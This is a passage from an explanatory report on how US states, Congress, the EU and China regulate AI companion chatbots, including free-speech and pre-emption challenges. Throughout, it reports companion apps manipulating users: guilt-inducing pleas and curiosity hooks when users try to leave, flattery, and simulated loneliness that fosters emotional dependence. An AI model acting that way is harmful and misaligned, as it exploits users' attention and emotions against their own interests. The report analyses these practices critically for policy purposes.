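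It probably would not apply to the curiosity hook, the most effective tactic in those experiments, because a hook does not simulate distress or arouse guilt. Oregon's legislators seem to have banned the messages that sound most manipulative rather than those that delay people longest. (Oregon also restricts statements that "simulate emotional dependence on the user". That phrase refers to the chatbot pretending to need the child, not to the child needing the chatbot.)

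Washington's law is broader. It requires reasonable measures against techniques that cause a companion to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026). Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists the law's examples, which include prompting users to return for companionship, praising them excessively, discouraging breaks, simulating loneliness when they try to leave, and producing outputs designed to promote emotional dependence on the chatbot. A curiosity hook is easier to fit into this law because the hook discourages users from leaving, but the company could reply that wanting to hear a secret is not an emotional relationship.

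Both sets of rules protect only minors. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out that Washington's duties apply if the company "knows" that the user is a minor, whereas in Oregon a reason to believe it is enough. If a 14-year-old enters a false birth date and then spends the evening discussing her eighth-grade maths teacher, Oregon's rules would probably protect her, but in Washington the company could argue that it never knew her age.

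According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of specified harmful interactions. This is much stricter than requiring companies to take reasonable precautions, because language models are capable of producing almost anything.

### California's second law

In September 2026, California replaced its rules for minors with Adam's Law. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps the earlier definition of a companion chatbot but adds duties about the product's design. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable measures to reduce them. For a child's account, push notifications and persistent memory must be off by default, with some allowance for memory from age 16. The default limits on use are one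 hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

Companies that allow children must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of conduct. One is "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support", which, like part of Washington's list, concerns the child's dependence on the chatbot. Others include suggesting that a child needs to return frequently, flattering a child out of proportion to the context, and presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. Encouraging reliance is hard to distinguish from simply being available. A chatbot that tells a lonely child "you can always talk to me" probably encourages reliance, but one that listens kindly every night may create just as much reliance without saying anything that breaks the rule.

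Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027, but the law also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, with no delayed date for the deletion. New California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so for six months neither the old three-hourly break reminders nor the new limits appear to be required. This looks like a drafting mistake, which the legislature could still correct.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child can also sue, but emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", a higher bar than SB 243's injury in fact. Independent audits begin in 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Few businesses that make only companion apps have revenue close to that, so the audits will mainly cover large technology companies.

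A company that does not want to check ages can give every user the protections meant for children, which could also benefit adults, though only by accident. But a company selling simulated friendship is unlikely to do this, because the restrictions would remove much of what its adult customers pay for.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York's second law is the most detailed attempt yet to list the features that make a chatbot seem like a friend. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, as Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports, and the official text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), gives an effective date of 1 January 2027. Where it applies, a chatbot may not:

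- suggest that it is human, is alive or experiences human emotions
- imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure
- present outputs as its personal opinions, or make emotional appeals
- engage in "flattery or sycophancy"
- ask about the user's emotions, or comment on them, beyond a direct response to a prompt
- use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago
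- deceive minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature
- promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help
- pursue engagement in ways that override its safety guardrails
- produce sexually explicit material.

The twelfth category lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

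The law covers generative AI systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", so it includes general assistants. A research or productivity tool is exempt only if it cannot answer questions on other topics.

Although the law is meant for minors, it also affects adults who have not proved their age. A company may provide the restricted features only if it does not know the user to be a minor and has used an approved method to establish that the user is not one. Ticking a box marked "over 18" is not enough. If the man in the companion case lived in New York and declined an age check, his app would have to stop its emotional appeals, though the company might refuse to serve him instead. Until the woman in the assistant case proved her age, her assistant could not flatter her. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that removing the flattery could improve her judgement of her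 own quarrels, but the company could restore it as soon as she proved she was an adult.

Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called the New York bill "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". Critics mainly object to its breadth. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar. The law might bar the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn her. It also refers to features that produce a listed output "at any point", so a single compliment might violate it. Unlike California's law, it has no defence of reasonable measures.

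The industry group Tech:NYC warns that companies may restrict tutoring tools and homework help. The objection is serious, because a chatbot that calls itself a child's tutor arguably implies a professional relationship, and one that brings up the child's earlier trouble with fractions may be using a personal matter. A chatbot that just gives answers avoids both problems, but in the study by Bastani and colleagues it harmed students' later work more than a tutor that guided them did. A rule against emotional dependence could therefore encourage cognitive dependence, unless the attorney general's regulations allow for tutors.

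### Bills in Congress

Congress has left most regulation of companion chatbots to the states, although several federal bills are pending. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one of them, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. The original version would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify every user's age, and require chatbots to disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. A Senate committee has since amended the bill.

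A House bill from July 2026 would instead require companies to assess emotional dependence. These assessments could fill some of the gaps in the research, but they would achieve little if companies could keep the results private or had no duty to act on them.

The CHATBOT Act, the SAFE KIDS Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act are also before Congress. None of these bills appears to have become law, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

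### What counts as a companion?

States have defined the chatbots their laws cover by purpose, by capability or by conversation alone, and each definition has drawn criticism. A definition based on purpose leaves out many of the products that people use for company. In Kirk and colleagues' survey of British adults, far more of those who had turned to AI for company or support had used general assistants than companion apps. A Virginia state commission concluded that the distinction between companions and other chatbots is not meaningful for policy. The survey supports that conclusion, at least for rules about how chatbots affect lonely people.

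Businesses worry that these laws will cover too many products. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* gives the example of a hotel's virtual concierge that charms guests into chatting longer and perhaps booking a longer stay. SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service, which probably covers the concierge if it sticks to bookings and restaurants, but is less likely to if it also discusses personal matters such as a guest's divorce. The Business Council argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of New York's second bill would cover educational and research tools and "effectively ban minors" from using them. The Reason Foundation asked for testable requirements based on "concrete product features" in its comments on Washington's bill, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended*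 (2026).

Much of this dispute disappears if a law bans specific conduct. A law could ban every chatbot in the country from pleading with people who say goodbye, because no useful product needs to do that. A ban on remembering personal details is different because memory is valuable in a general assistant and, as Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests, may have little effect on attachment. New York's second law combines a very broad definition with very broad restrictions, which is why critics can easily find examples. Oregon's rule on goodbyes would cause few problems even under New York's definition.

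### Who the laws leave out

Most of the protection against manipulation applies only to users under 18. MultiState notes that some states apply certain restrictions to everyone so that companies don't have to verify ages, but the Oregon and Washington rules that best fit the companion case don't protect adults. Children may well need more protection, but De Freitas and colleagues tested manipulative farewells on adults, so the best evidence that such messages work concerns people these rules don't cover.

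The man in the companion case would gain little from the laws for adults. New York would require his app to tell him up to once a day that it is not human, but he already knows this. The reminder required every three hours might never appear, since most regular users in the MIT Media Lab's survey kept their sessions under an hour. California would require a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the app for a human. The crisis protocol would help him only if he mentioned suicide or self-harm. If he were 17 and lived in Oregon, a company with reason to believe he was a minor would have to take reasonable measures to stop the app's pleas at bedtime and any that appeared when he tried to delete his account.

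The woman in the assistant case would gain even less. Her assistant is covered in states such as Colorado, but the company mainly has to tell her that she is using AI and refer her to help if she is in crisis. These laws don't limit how much of an adult's writing or decision-making a chatbot may take over, and some of their exemptions even favour that kind of use. New York's first law excludes products designed and marketed for efficiency or research, and Oregon's excludes software that operates solely for education or productivity. Legislators regarded such tools as harmless because users don't become romantically attached to them, but people do hand over their work to them.

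Adam's Law could affect cognitive dependence among children, because if a chatbot counts as a companion, the default two-hour daily limit includes time spent using it for homework. But Liu and colleagues found that participants performed worse unaided after sessions of about 15 minutes, and a child could have the chatbot write all her essays in much less than two hours a day.

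## How do the proposed EU KIDS Act and China's rules restrict emotional dependence?

Since 15 July 2026, China has banned companion chatbots from obstructing adults or children who want to leave. The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed two months later, would stop companies from giving chatbots features that are likely to make minors emotionally dependent. It would cover general assistants as well as companions but would not protect adults. Neither the Chinese rules nor the proposed act addresses the loss of a person's ability to write or make decisions without AI.

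### Parliament's call for a minimum age

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, found that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions, although general laws might apply to them. Members of the Parliament had already asked for stronger rules. The European Parliament's *Protection of minors online* (2025), a non-binding resolution of 26 November, describes minors as more vulnerable to AI companions and chatbots because their cognitive abilities are still developing. Most of the resolution concerns social media and video games, but it also calls for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree.

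In its reply, the European Commission (2026) cited its 2025 guidelines under the DSA, which include safeguards on certain AI features. Those guidelines are not binding either. They explain Article 28 of the DSA, which requires online platforms to protect minors, so they do not cover an app that offers only private conversations. Galissaire (2026) notes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that Article 28 also exempts micro and small enterprises.

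### What the KIDS Act would require of chatbots

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would regulate the design of chatbots rather than adopt Parliament's age limit for companions. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that chatbots and assistants would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, which would reduce the risk of emotional dependence. The proposal does set an age limit for certain social networks and video-sharing services, where children under 15 could not open accounts by themselves.

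The relevant rules are in Article 14, which covers "AI companions" and "general conversational chatbots" that are accessible to minors. Roeingh finds it hard to predict where the boundary between the two categories will fall, but this matters little legally because the same duties apply to both. A company therefore could not avoid the rules by marketing its companion as an assistant, which might work under New York's first law.

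A French survey supports this broad scope. In June, YouGov questioned 970 children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents (Galissaire, 2026, *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*). Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used a general-purpose AI tool at least once a week, and 14% of those who used generative AI said they confided in it.

Article 14 would require providers to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, chatbots could not reuse what a minor had said in earlier conversations unless safety required it. The Commission argues in Recital 32 that lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Critics reply that memory can also protect children. Providers would have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards.

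The proposal would also stop social networks, video-sharing platforms and games from switching on a chatbot automatically, displaying it prominently or encouraging minors to use it, and would require them to make opting out easy. Snapchat currently switches on My AI automatically and displays it prominently, but it could easily comply by moving the chatbot and leaving it off until someone asks for it.

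The word "likely" makes Article 14 easier to enforce than the AI Act's ban on manipulation, because a regulator would not also have to show that significant harm was likely. The regulator would still need evidence of how a feature affects children, and the month-long trials described earlier tested only adults. A provider could also argue that a feature that misleads a 10-year-old has little effect on a 17-year-old. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises always to be there. Each message looks harmless on its own, so a regulator would need to examine weeks of conversation or the company's own tests.

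Roeingh also sees a gap in the proposal because Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, although training can make a chatbot agreeable and humanlike. This gap seems minor because the duty covers the behaviour of the finished system. If training led a chatbot to encourage emotional dependence in children, the company would still have to stop that behaviour.

The exemption for micro and small enterprises is more worrying. They would have to assess risks before release but not monitor them afterwards. Dependence takes weeks or months to develop, so the exemption would remove the check most likely to detect it. A small team can run a companion app on another company's model, and may have done little testing before release.

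The Act is still a proposal, as Fernandes and Palumbo noted on 1 December. The Parliament and the Council have to agree on a text before any of these duties can apply. Members who wanted an age limit for companions may try to restore it.

### How China's rules changed before they took effect

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published its draft rules on 27 December 2025 and accepted comments until 25 January. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation, from controlling online content to addressing broader risks to society. The CAC and four other departments issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services, on 10 April 2026. It still controls content, and the first item on its list of banned activities includes generating material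 that incites subversion or contradicts "socialist core values".

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, in force since 15 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Humanlike services that interact emotionally with people | Only those with sustained emotional interaction |
| Detecting dependence | A duty to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence | No separate duty to assess, but companies must be able to warn of excessive dependence |
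| Long sessions | A reminder to pause after two hours | A reminder to watch the time, every two hours |
| Explicit talk of suicide | A person takes over the conversation, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives, and parental consent for other humanlike services under 14 |
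| Older people | No simulation of their relatives | Guidance on healthy use and prominent risk warnings |
| Fines under the rules themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The Carnegie Endowment had asked whether the draft would cover only companions or virtually every chatbot. The final version is considerably narrower, exempting customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools as long as they do not involve sustained emotional interaction. A general assistant used for help with spreadsheets is exempt, but it is less clear whether the rules apply once the user starts talking to it about his divorce every night. The Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the definitions as imprecise and recommend a general definition followed by a list of examples.

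China's final rules protect children more than the draft did, and older people less. The draft would have let companies provide a 16-year-old with a virtual girlfriend if a guardian agreed, which the final rules prohibit. The draft would also have prevented an 80-year-old widow from using a chatbot that imitated her late husband. The final rules contain no such ban, and they encourage companies to expand companionship for older people.

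### Leaving a conversation

Article 19 of the final rules addresses manipulative farewells. Companies must provide an easy way to leave. When a user asks to leave through an on-screen control, a voice command or a keyword, the company must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the user by continuing the interaction. The draft applied this duty only to emotional companionship, but the final version covers every service within the rules.

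This rule protects the man in the companion case better than any other so far. A regulator would not need to show that the pleas had harmed him or changed a decision, and it would not matter that he is a healthy adult. The rule also covers the curiosity hook, because promising a secret continues the interaction just as pleading does. Oregon's ban on guilt-inducing messages probably misses that tactic. The company could argue that "I'm going to bed" is conversation and not a request to leave, but this argument would be weak if its software had recognised the message as a goodbye and answered with a plea.

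The rules would not stop the app from contacting him the next morning to say it missed him. Article 19 also concerns leaving the service, so it may not help him cancel his subscription.

Article 2 limits China's rules to services for the public in mainland China. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, runs the companion app Xingye there and offers Talkie abroad. Talkie was among the apps that De Freitas and colleagues found using manipulative farewells. Article 19 applies to Xingye but does not protect Talkie's users in other countries.

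### Warnings and the detection of dependence

Article 8 bans services from catering excessively to users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. The wording appears to require all of these effects, so flattery alone would not break the rule, and a regulator acting for the man would have to show that the app had damaged his friendships, which is difficult. Article 10 avoids that difficulty by banning companies from making dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of their service. Internal documents could prove such a goal, but a company that wanted only longer conversations could say that dependence was a side effect.

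Under Article 18, a company that finds signs of excessive dependence must remind the user, by a pop-up or similarly noticeable means, that AI is generating the replies. Although this duty arises only when a company finds such signs, companies still need some way of recognising them, because Article 10 requires the ability to warn of excessive dependence. The CAC seems to have removed the draft's explicit duty to assess users, but companies still need to assess them to comply.

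Neither reminder would help the man more than the American states' notices would. The final wording on long sessions is also gentler than the draft, since it reminds users to keep track of the time instead of telling them to pause.

Companies have firmer duties in a crisis. If a user's mood swings to an extreme, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly in danger of suicide or is suffering a major financial loss, the company must intervene and contact their guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 therefore requires companies to collect users' ages and the details of these contacts when users register.

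Companies must identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits and regular reminders of the real world. They must also let parents receive risk alerts, see an overview of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. Users wrongly classified as minors can appeal.

None of these rules helps the woman in the assistant case. Her assistant drafts emails and gives advice, so it probably falls within the exemptions for work and question-answering tools.

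### Security assessments and penalties

A company must carry out a security assessment when it launches a humanlike service, adds related functions or makes a major technical change. It must also do so once it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how long people use the service, their ages and how the company handles crises, but the list of topics does not mention dependence by name. The company submits the assessment to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews such reports every year. These reports could provide some of the missing evidence on heavy use, although the rules do not require companies to publish them.

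If other laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction or suspend new registrations. A company that refuses to comply, or commits a serious violation, can be ordered to shut down the service and fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation has harmed someone's life or health. Even the maximum is less than $30,000, far below the €35 million that a company risks under the AI Act. Closure is a much more serious threat. App stores must also check whether a companion app has completed its assessment, and can refuse or remove one that breaks the rules, so a regulator can pressure hundreds of small developers through a few large companies.

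TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* reported in August that the rules were already affecting China's companion industry. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all have platforms where users can create companions, and these platforms must now undergo safety evaluations. This early effect on the industry does not show that users have become less dependent. A company can withdraw its virtual partners for teenagers within a day, but it would take months of data to tell whether those teenagers spent more time with friends or moved to another app.

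### The privacy cost of detecting dependence

The KIDS Act would mainly require companies to study their products, whereas China's rules also require them to monitor individual users. A European provider could test its farewell messages before release, then use anonymous totals to track how often children keep typing after they say goodbye. A Chinese provider must recognise when a particular user is becoming too dependent, which means analysing how often that person talks to the companion and perhaps what they tell it.

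Companies already hold these conversations, but using them to judge someone's mental state is a further intrusion. A man may not want the sister he named as his emergency contact to learn that he has been confiding in a chatbot. Companies must also keep logs and cooperate with inspections by government departments, including the police. The rules do let users copy and delete their chats, and companies generally need consent to share them with third parties. The draft would have required separate consent to train models on any of a user's conversations, but the final version requires it only for sensitive personal information.

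Monitoring can help a user who deteriorates while most others are fine, whom a product-wide test would miss. This is a good reason to look for signs that a user is suicidal, because a quick response may save a life. It is a much weaker reason to look for dependence if the user then receives only a pop-up telling him something he knows. The rule on leaving probably does more against dependence, and it requires no judgement about anyone's state of mind.

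Europe would still face some of the privacy problem, because a provider that wanted to keep memory and simulated friendship for adults would need a way to tell adults from children.

Neither text gives companies a clear measure of dependence. China's rules refer to "excessive" dependence without defining it, and the two-hour reminder depends only on time. According to Roeingh, the KIDS Act leaves providers to predict when a design will turn attachment into dependence. Dong and Wang criticise China's rules for classifying vulnerable people by a single criterion and want them to consider mental state as well. That could extend special protection to a depressed 50-year-old man. But companies would have to monitor users even more to find out who was depressed.

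### Would lonely people lose a source of comfort?

A therapist told TechRadar that feeling heard and accepted can be meaningful, even when the listener is a machine. The studies of loneliness described earlier give this objection some weight. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Washington think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) makes the related argument that bans and age checks risk cutting children off from beneficial tools. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

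The Chinese drafters accept part of this argument. Caixin Global's *China Proposes Limits on AI Companion Apps to Curb Addiction* (2025) says the draft aims to curb addiction and protect users' mental health. The government also wants the industry to grow, and Dong and Wang cite a 2025 State Council policy that calls for faster development of AI companions. The final rules encourage companies to use the technology to care for children and older people, and they let adults keep their virtual partners. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* says concern about dependence and psychological harm centred on minors and older adults.

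The objection is strongest for lonely teenagers in China. China's rules bar a 17-year-old from having a virtual partner even if her parents approve, and it is unclear whether a virtual best friend counts as a similarly intimate relationship. The KIDS Act is more flexible because it targets features that foster dependence, not companionship itself. A chatbot could still listen to a teenager who had nobody to sit with at lunch, but it would not normally be allowed to remember the conversation the next day, which might make it less comforting.

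Parental controls would preserve more of that comfort, but parents are unlikely to use them if they do not know that their child uses a chatbot. In the French survey, parents estimated that 26% of 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose AI at least weekly, compared with the 40% that the children reported.

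## Could free-speech rights or federal pre-emption block the American laws?

Free-speech rights could block some of the state laws. The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and nearly everything a companion chatbot does consists of words. Courts would probably uphold a requirement to tell users they are talking to AI, but they might well strike down a broad ban on simulated affection, especially one that covered adults. Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, is a smaller threat for now because Congress has not passed a law that would override these. No company appears to have challenged a companion-chatbot law yet, so predictions rest on cases about social media and other kinds of AI.

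### Whose speech is it?

The First Amendment limits the damages courts can award as well as the laws states can pass, so Character Technologies used it as a defence in *Garcia*. Software has no constitutional rights, so the company had to show that the chatbot's output involved the rights of some person or business. FIRE, a free-speech group, argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the output was expressive because people make editorial decisions when they train and design a chatbot. CAFE, a legal commentary site, describes another brief, in which the law professors Volokh and Bambauer relied on users' right to receive information and to use tools to create it.

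Judge Anne Conway was not persuaded that the output was speech. She wrote that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", according to Courthouse News. But AP's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports that she let the company assert its users' right to receive the output. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology calls the ruling a "punt" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The case then settled, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts it with a Georgia state ruling that suggested chatbot output could be expressive.

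Higher courts will probably give most chatbot output some free-speech protection, if only because people have a right to read it. Without it, a state could ban chatbots from criticising its governor.

### Does the law target content or design?

States can regulate protected speech, but courts examine some laws much more strictly than others. If a law depends on what a speaker says, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. If a law applies regardless of what is said, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, and the law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

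In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws on how social networks moderate posts. The majority said a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts under its own standards, but left open whether this is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett questioned whether a platform that leaves such decisions to AI still expresses anything. Conway relied on Barrett's opinion in *Garcia*, wrongly in FIRE's view.

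The Supreme Court also sent both cases back because the trade groups had challenged the laws as a whole without examining all their applications. Such challenges can take years. In June 2026, according to Masnick and Gellis of the blog Techdirt, the Florida judge refused to decide the case without a trial, five years after he first blocked the law.

The most useful precedent for chatbots is the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), which concerned a California law requiring parental consent before minors can see "addictive feeds". The court refused to block the rule on feeds because whether a feed is expressive depends on the facts, and it rejected the argument that "addictive feed" was too vague. But it found that a ban on showing minors a post's like count was probably unconstitutional because it suppressed specific information. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California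 Over Social Media Access Law* reports that Meta and other companies have since filed their own suits. The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal trial courts in five of the twelve states with companion-chatbot laws: California, Hawaii, Idaho, Oregon and Washington.

By this reasoning, a time limit or a ban on push notifications is fairly safe because it applies regardless of what the chatbot says. Oregon's ban on messages that simulate loneliness is riskier, since an official has to read a message to know whether it breaks the law. A state could reduce the risk by copying China's rule on leaving and requiring the app to end the conversation when a user says goodbye. That rule would not depend on the wording of the reply and would also stop the curiosity hook.

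### Can a state make a chatbot carry a notice?

The First Amendment also protects people from having to say what the government wants, but courts are more lenient about factual disclosures in commerce. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state can require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its product if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. A notice that a chatbot is AI fits this rule well. Repeating it every three hours to someone who already knows is harder to justify. FIRE objects to such reminders, as well as to age checks, time limits and a New York proposal to shut some companion chatbots down for 24 hours after a user mentions self-harm.

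Warnings about health effects are more vulnerable. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, is challenging Minnesota's warning law for social media. It notes that a federal court has already blocked a similar Colorado law, in a case now on appeal (NetChoice, 2026). It has brought comparable suits against California (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*) and, on 13 November, against New York. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, describes the New York case as being about forcing services to act as the state's mouthpiece.

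A state might want assistants to warn users, like the woman in the assistant case, that long-term use could weaken their writing. Because there is so little evidence on long-term use, a company could plausibly argue under these cases that the warning was neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

### Which duties are most at risk?

| Duty | Likely approach of a court | Risk of losing in court |
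|---|---|---|
| Notice that the user is talking to AI | Lenient test for factual disclosures | Low, but higher for frequent reminders |
| Crisis protocol | Strong state interest in preventing suicide | Low to moderate |
| Ban on simulated affection for minors | Probably content-based, though states have more freedom to protect children | Substantial |
| The same ban for adults | Probably strict scrutiny | High |

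A crisis protocol is slightly more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than a notice because a hotline number is not information about the company's own product. The Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) when it ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres tell clients about abortion services elsewhere. But hardly anyone disputes that suicidal people should hear about a hotline, and companies such as OpenAI already refer users to help.

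A ban on simulated affection is hard to separate from a restriction on content. Supporters of a ban for minors can argue that children are less able to recognise and resist manipulation, and that a company has no message of its own when its software tells a 13-year-old that it misses her. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and let Texas require age checks on pornography sites. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, infers from that case that a state may restrict a digital product if it could restrict the offline equivalent. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeal court, upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis criticise that ruling for relying on one-sided accounts of harm.

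Opponents can rely on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that states cannot create new categories of speech to keep from children, and that studies showing a correlation between the games and aggression did not prove that the games caused it. *Paxton* concerned sexual material that the law already allowed states to keep from minors, but there is no such tradition for expressions of affection, which are common in children's books.

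New York would struggle to defend its ban on flattery under the *Brown* standard, because the trials described earlier tested adults and did not show that a friendly manner harms health. Oregon's rule is narrower and much easier to defend, since it still allows children to have an affectionate companion that lets them leave.

The free-speech objection to a general ban is even stronger for adults. The man in the companion case knows he is talking to software and pays for its affectionate messages. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), a case about what people read and watch in their own homes, the Supreme Court recognised a right to receive material that satisfies a person's emotional needs. Novels and love songs also affect people's emotions, sometimes in unhealthy ways, and a state cannot ban them for that reason.

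Supporters of a ban can argue that an AI companion's affection can be a sales technique. Courts review limits on commercial speech less strictly than limits on other speech, and they do not protect misleading advertising at all. As under European consumer law, this argument is stronger against a companion's pleas for the user to stay than against affection in general.

For adults, a rule that applied only after a user says goodbye would have a much better chance of surviving a free-speech challenge than a general ban. The company may rely on users' right to receive its chatbot's words, but a user who types that he is going to bed has declined to receive more of them. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop certain advertisers from sending them mail, because nobody has a right to press a message on an unwilling recipient. The comparison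 is imperfect, since a chatbot user can close the app and may change his mind, but the law would be enforcing his own decision rather than a legislator's view of how he should spend his time.

### The nearest challenge so far

The sponsors of chatbot laws expected lawsuits. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's SB 243, himself raised possible constitutional problems with such measures, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025).

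The closest case concerns Minnesota's ban on tools that create fake nude pictures of identifiable people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued on 27 July 2026, days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts free speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that a federal judge refused to block the law on 4 September because xAI had waited too long and faced no irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on 2 October while the suit continues.

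That order is temporary, but it should worry states with chatbot laws, because few people defend fake nude images and their harm is much better established than the harm from simulated affection. A final decision by the Eighth Circuit would also bind federal trial courts in Iowa and Nebraska, which both have companion-chatbot laws.

### Does Section 230 protect generated text?

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. People therefore generally cannot sue a social network over a user's post. Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws.

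Section 230's protection does not cover information that the service helped to create. When a companion chatbot pleads with a user to stay, the company's model writes the plea, so Section 230 probably does not apply. A company has a better argument if the chatbot is quoting a website. It could also argue that the user caused the reply by typing a prompt, or that another user wrote the character, as often happens on Character.AI. But someone who asks for a friendly pirate has not written the pirate's plea to stay. No appeals court appears to have decided the issue.

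Companies also have difficulty using both defences together. A company that claims the output as its own speech under the First Amendment has to emphasise how much its staff shaped it, which weakens its argument under Section 230 that the output came from somebody else. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit drew on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and therefore fell outside Section 230. Chatbot companies can avoid this conflict by relying on users' right to receive information, so they may find that free-speech argument more attractive.

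### Can the president override state laws?

An executive order in December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and asked two other agencies to consider how federal rules might displace them. The order cannot override a state law by itself, so the administration still has to persuade a court that the law breaches the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law.

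The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported in June that the Commerce Department had missed its deadline, which left the Federal Communications Commission waiting to begin its work. An FTC statement on how its power to police deception might override certain state laws was more than two months late.

The task force has been more active in court, where in April it joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Colorado agreed to hold off on enforcing it against xAI until the court rules on a request to block the law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

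The December order contains a narrow exception for child safety. It tells the president's advisers to leave state child-safety laws out of the pre-emption bill they draft for Congress, but it does not stop the Justice Department from attacking such laws in court. Minnesota presented its ban on fake nudes partly as a response to child sexual abuse material, yet the department backed xAI, according to *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026). The exception would also do little for adults. Oregon's rule on goodbyes clearly protects children, but New York's notices and crisis referrals for adults might not count as child safety.

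Browning (2026), in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, warns that the threat of federal action may discourage states from passing laws on AI companions. Ten states passed such laws in the months after the order, so this has not happened on a large scale.

### What could Congress change?

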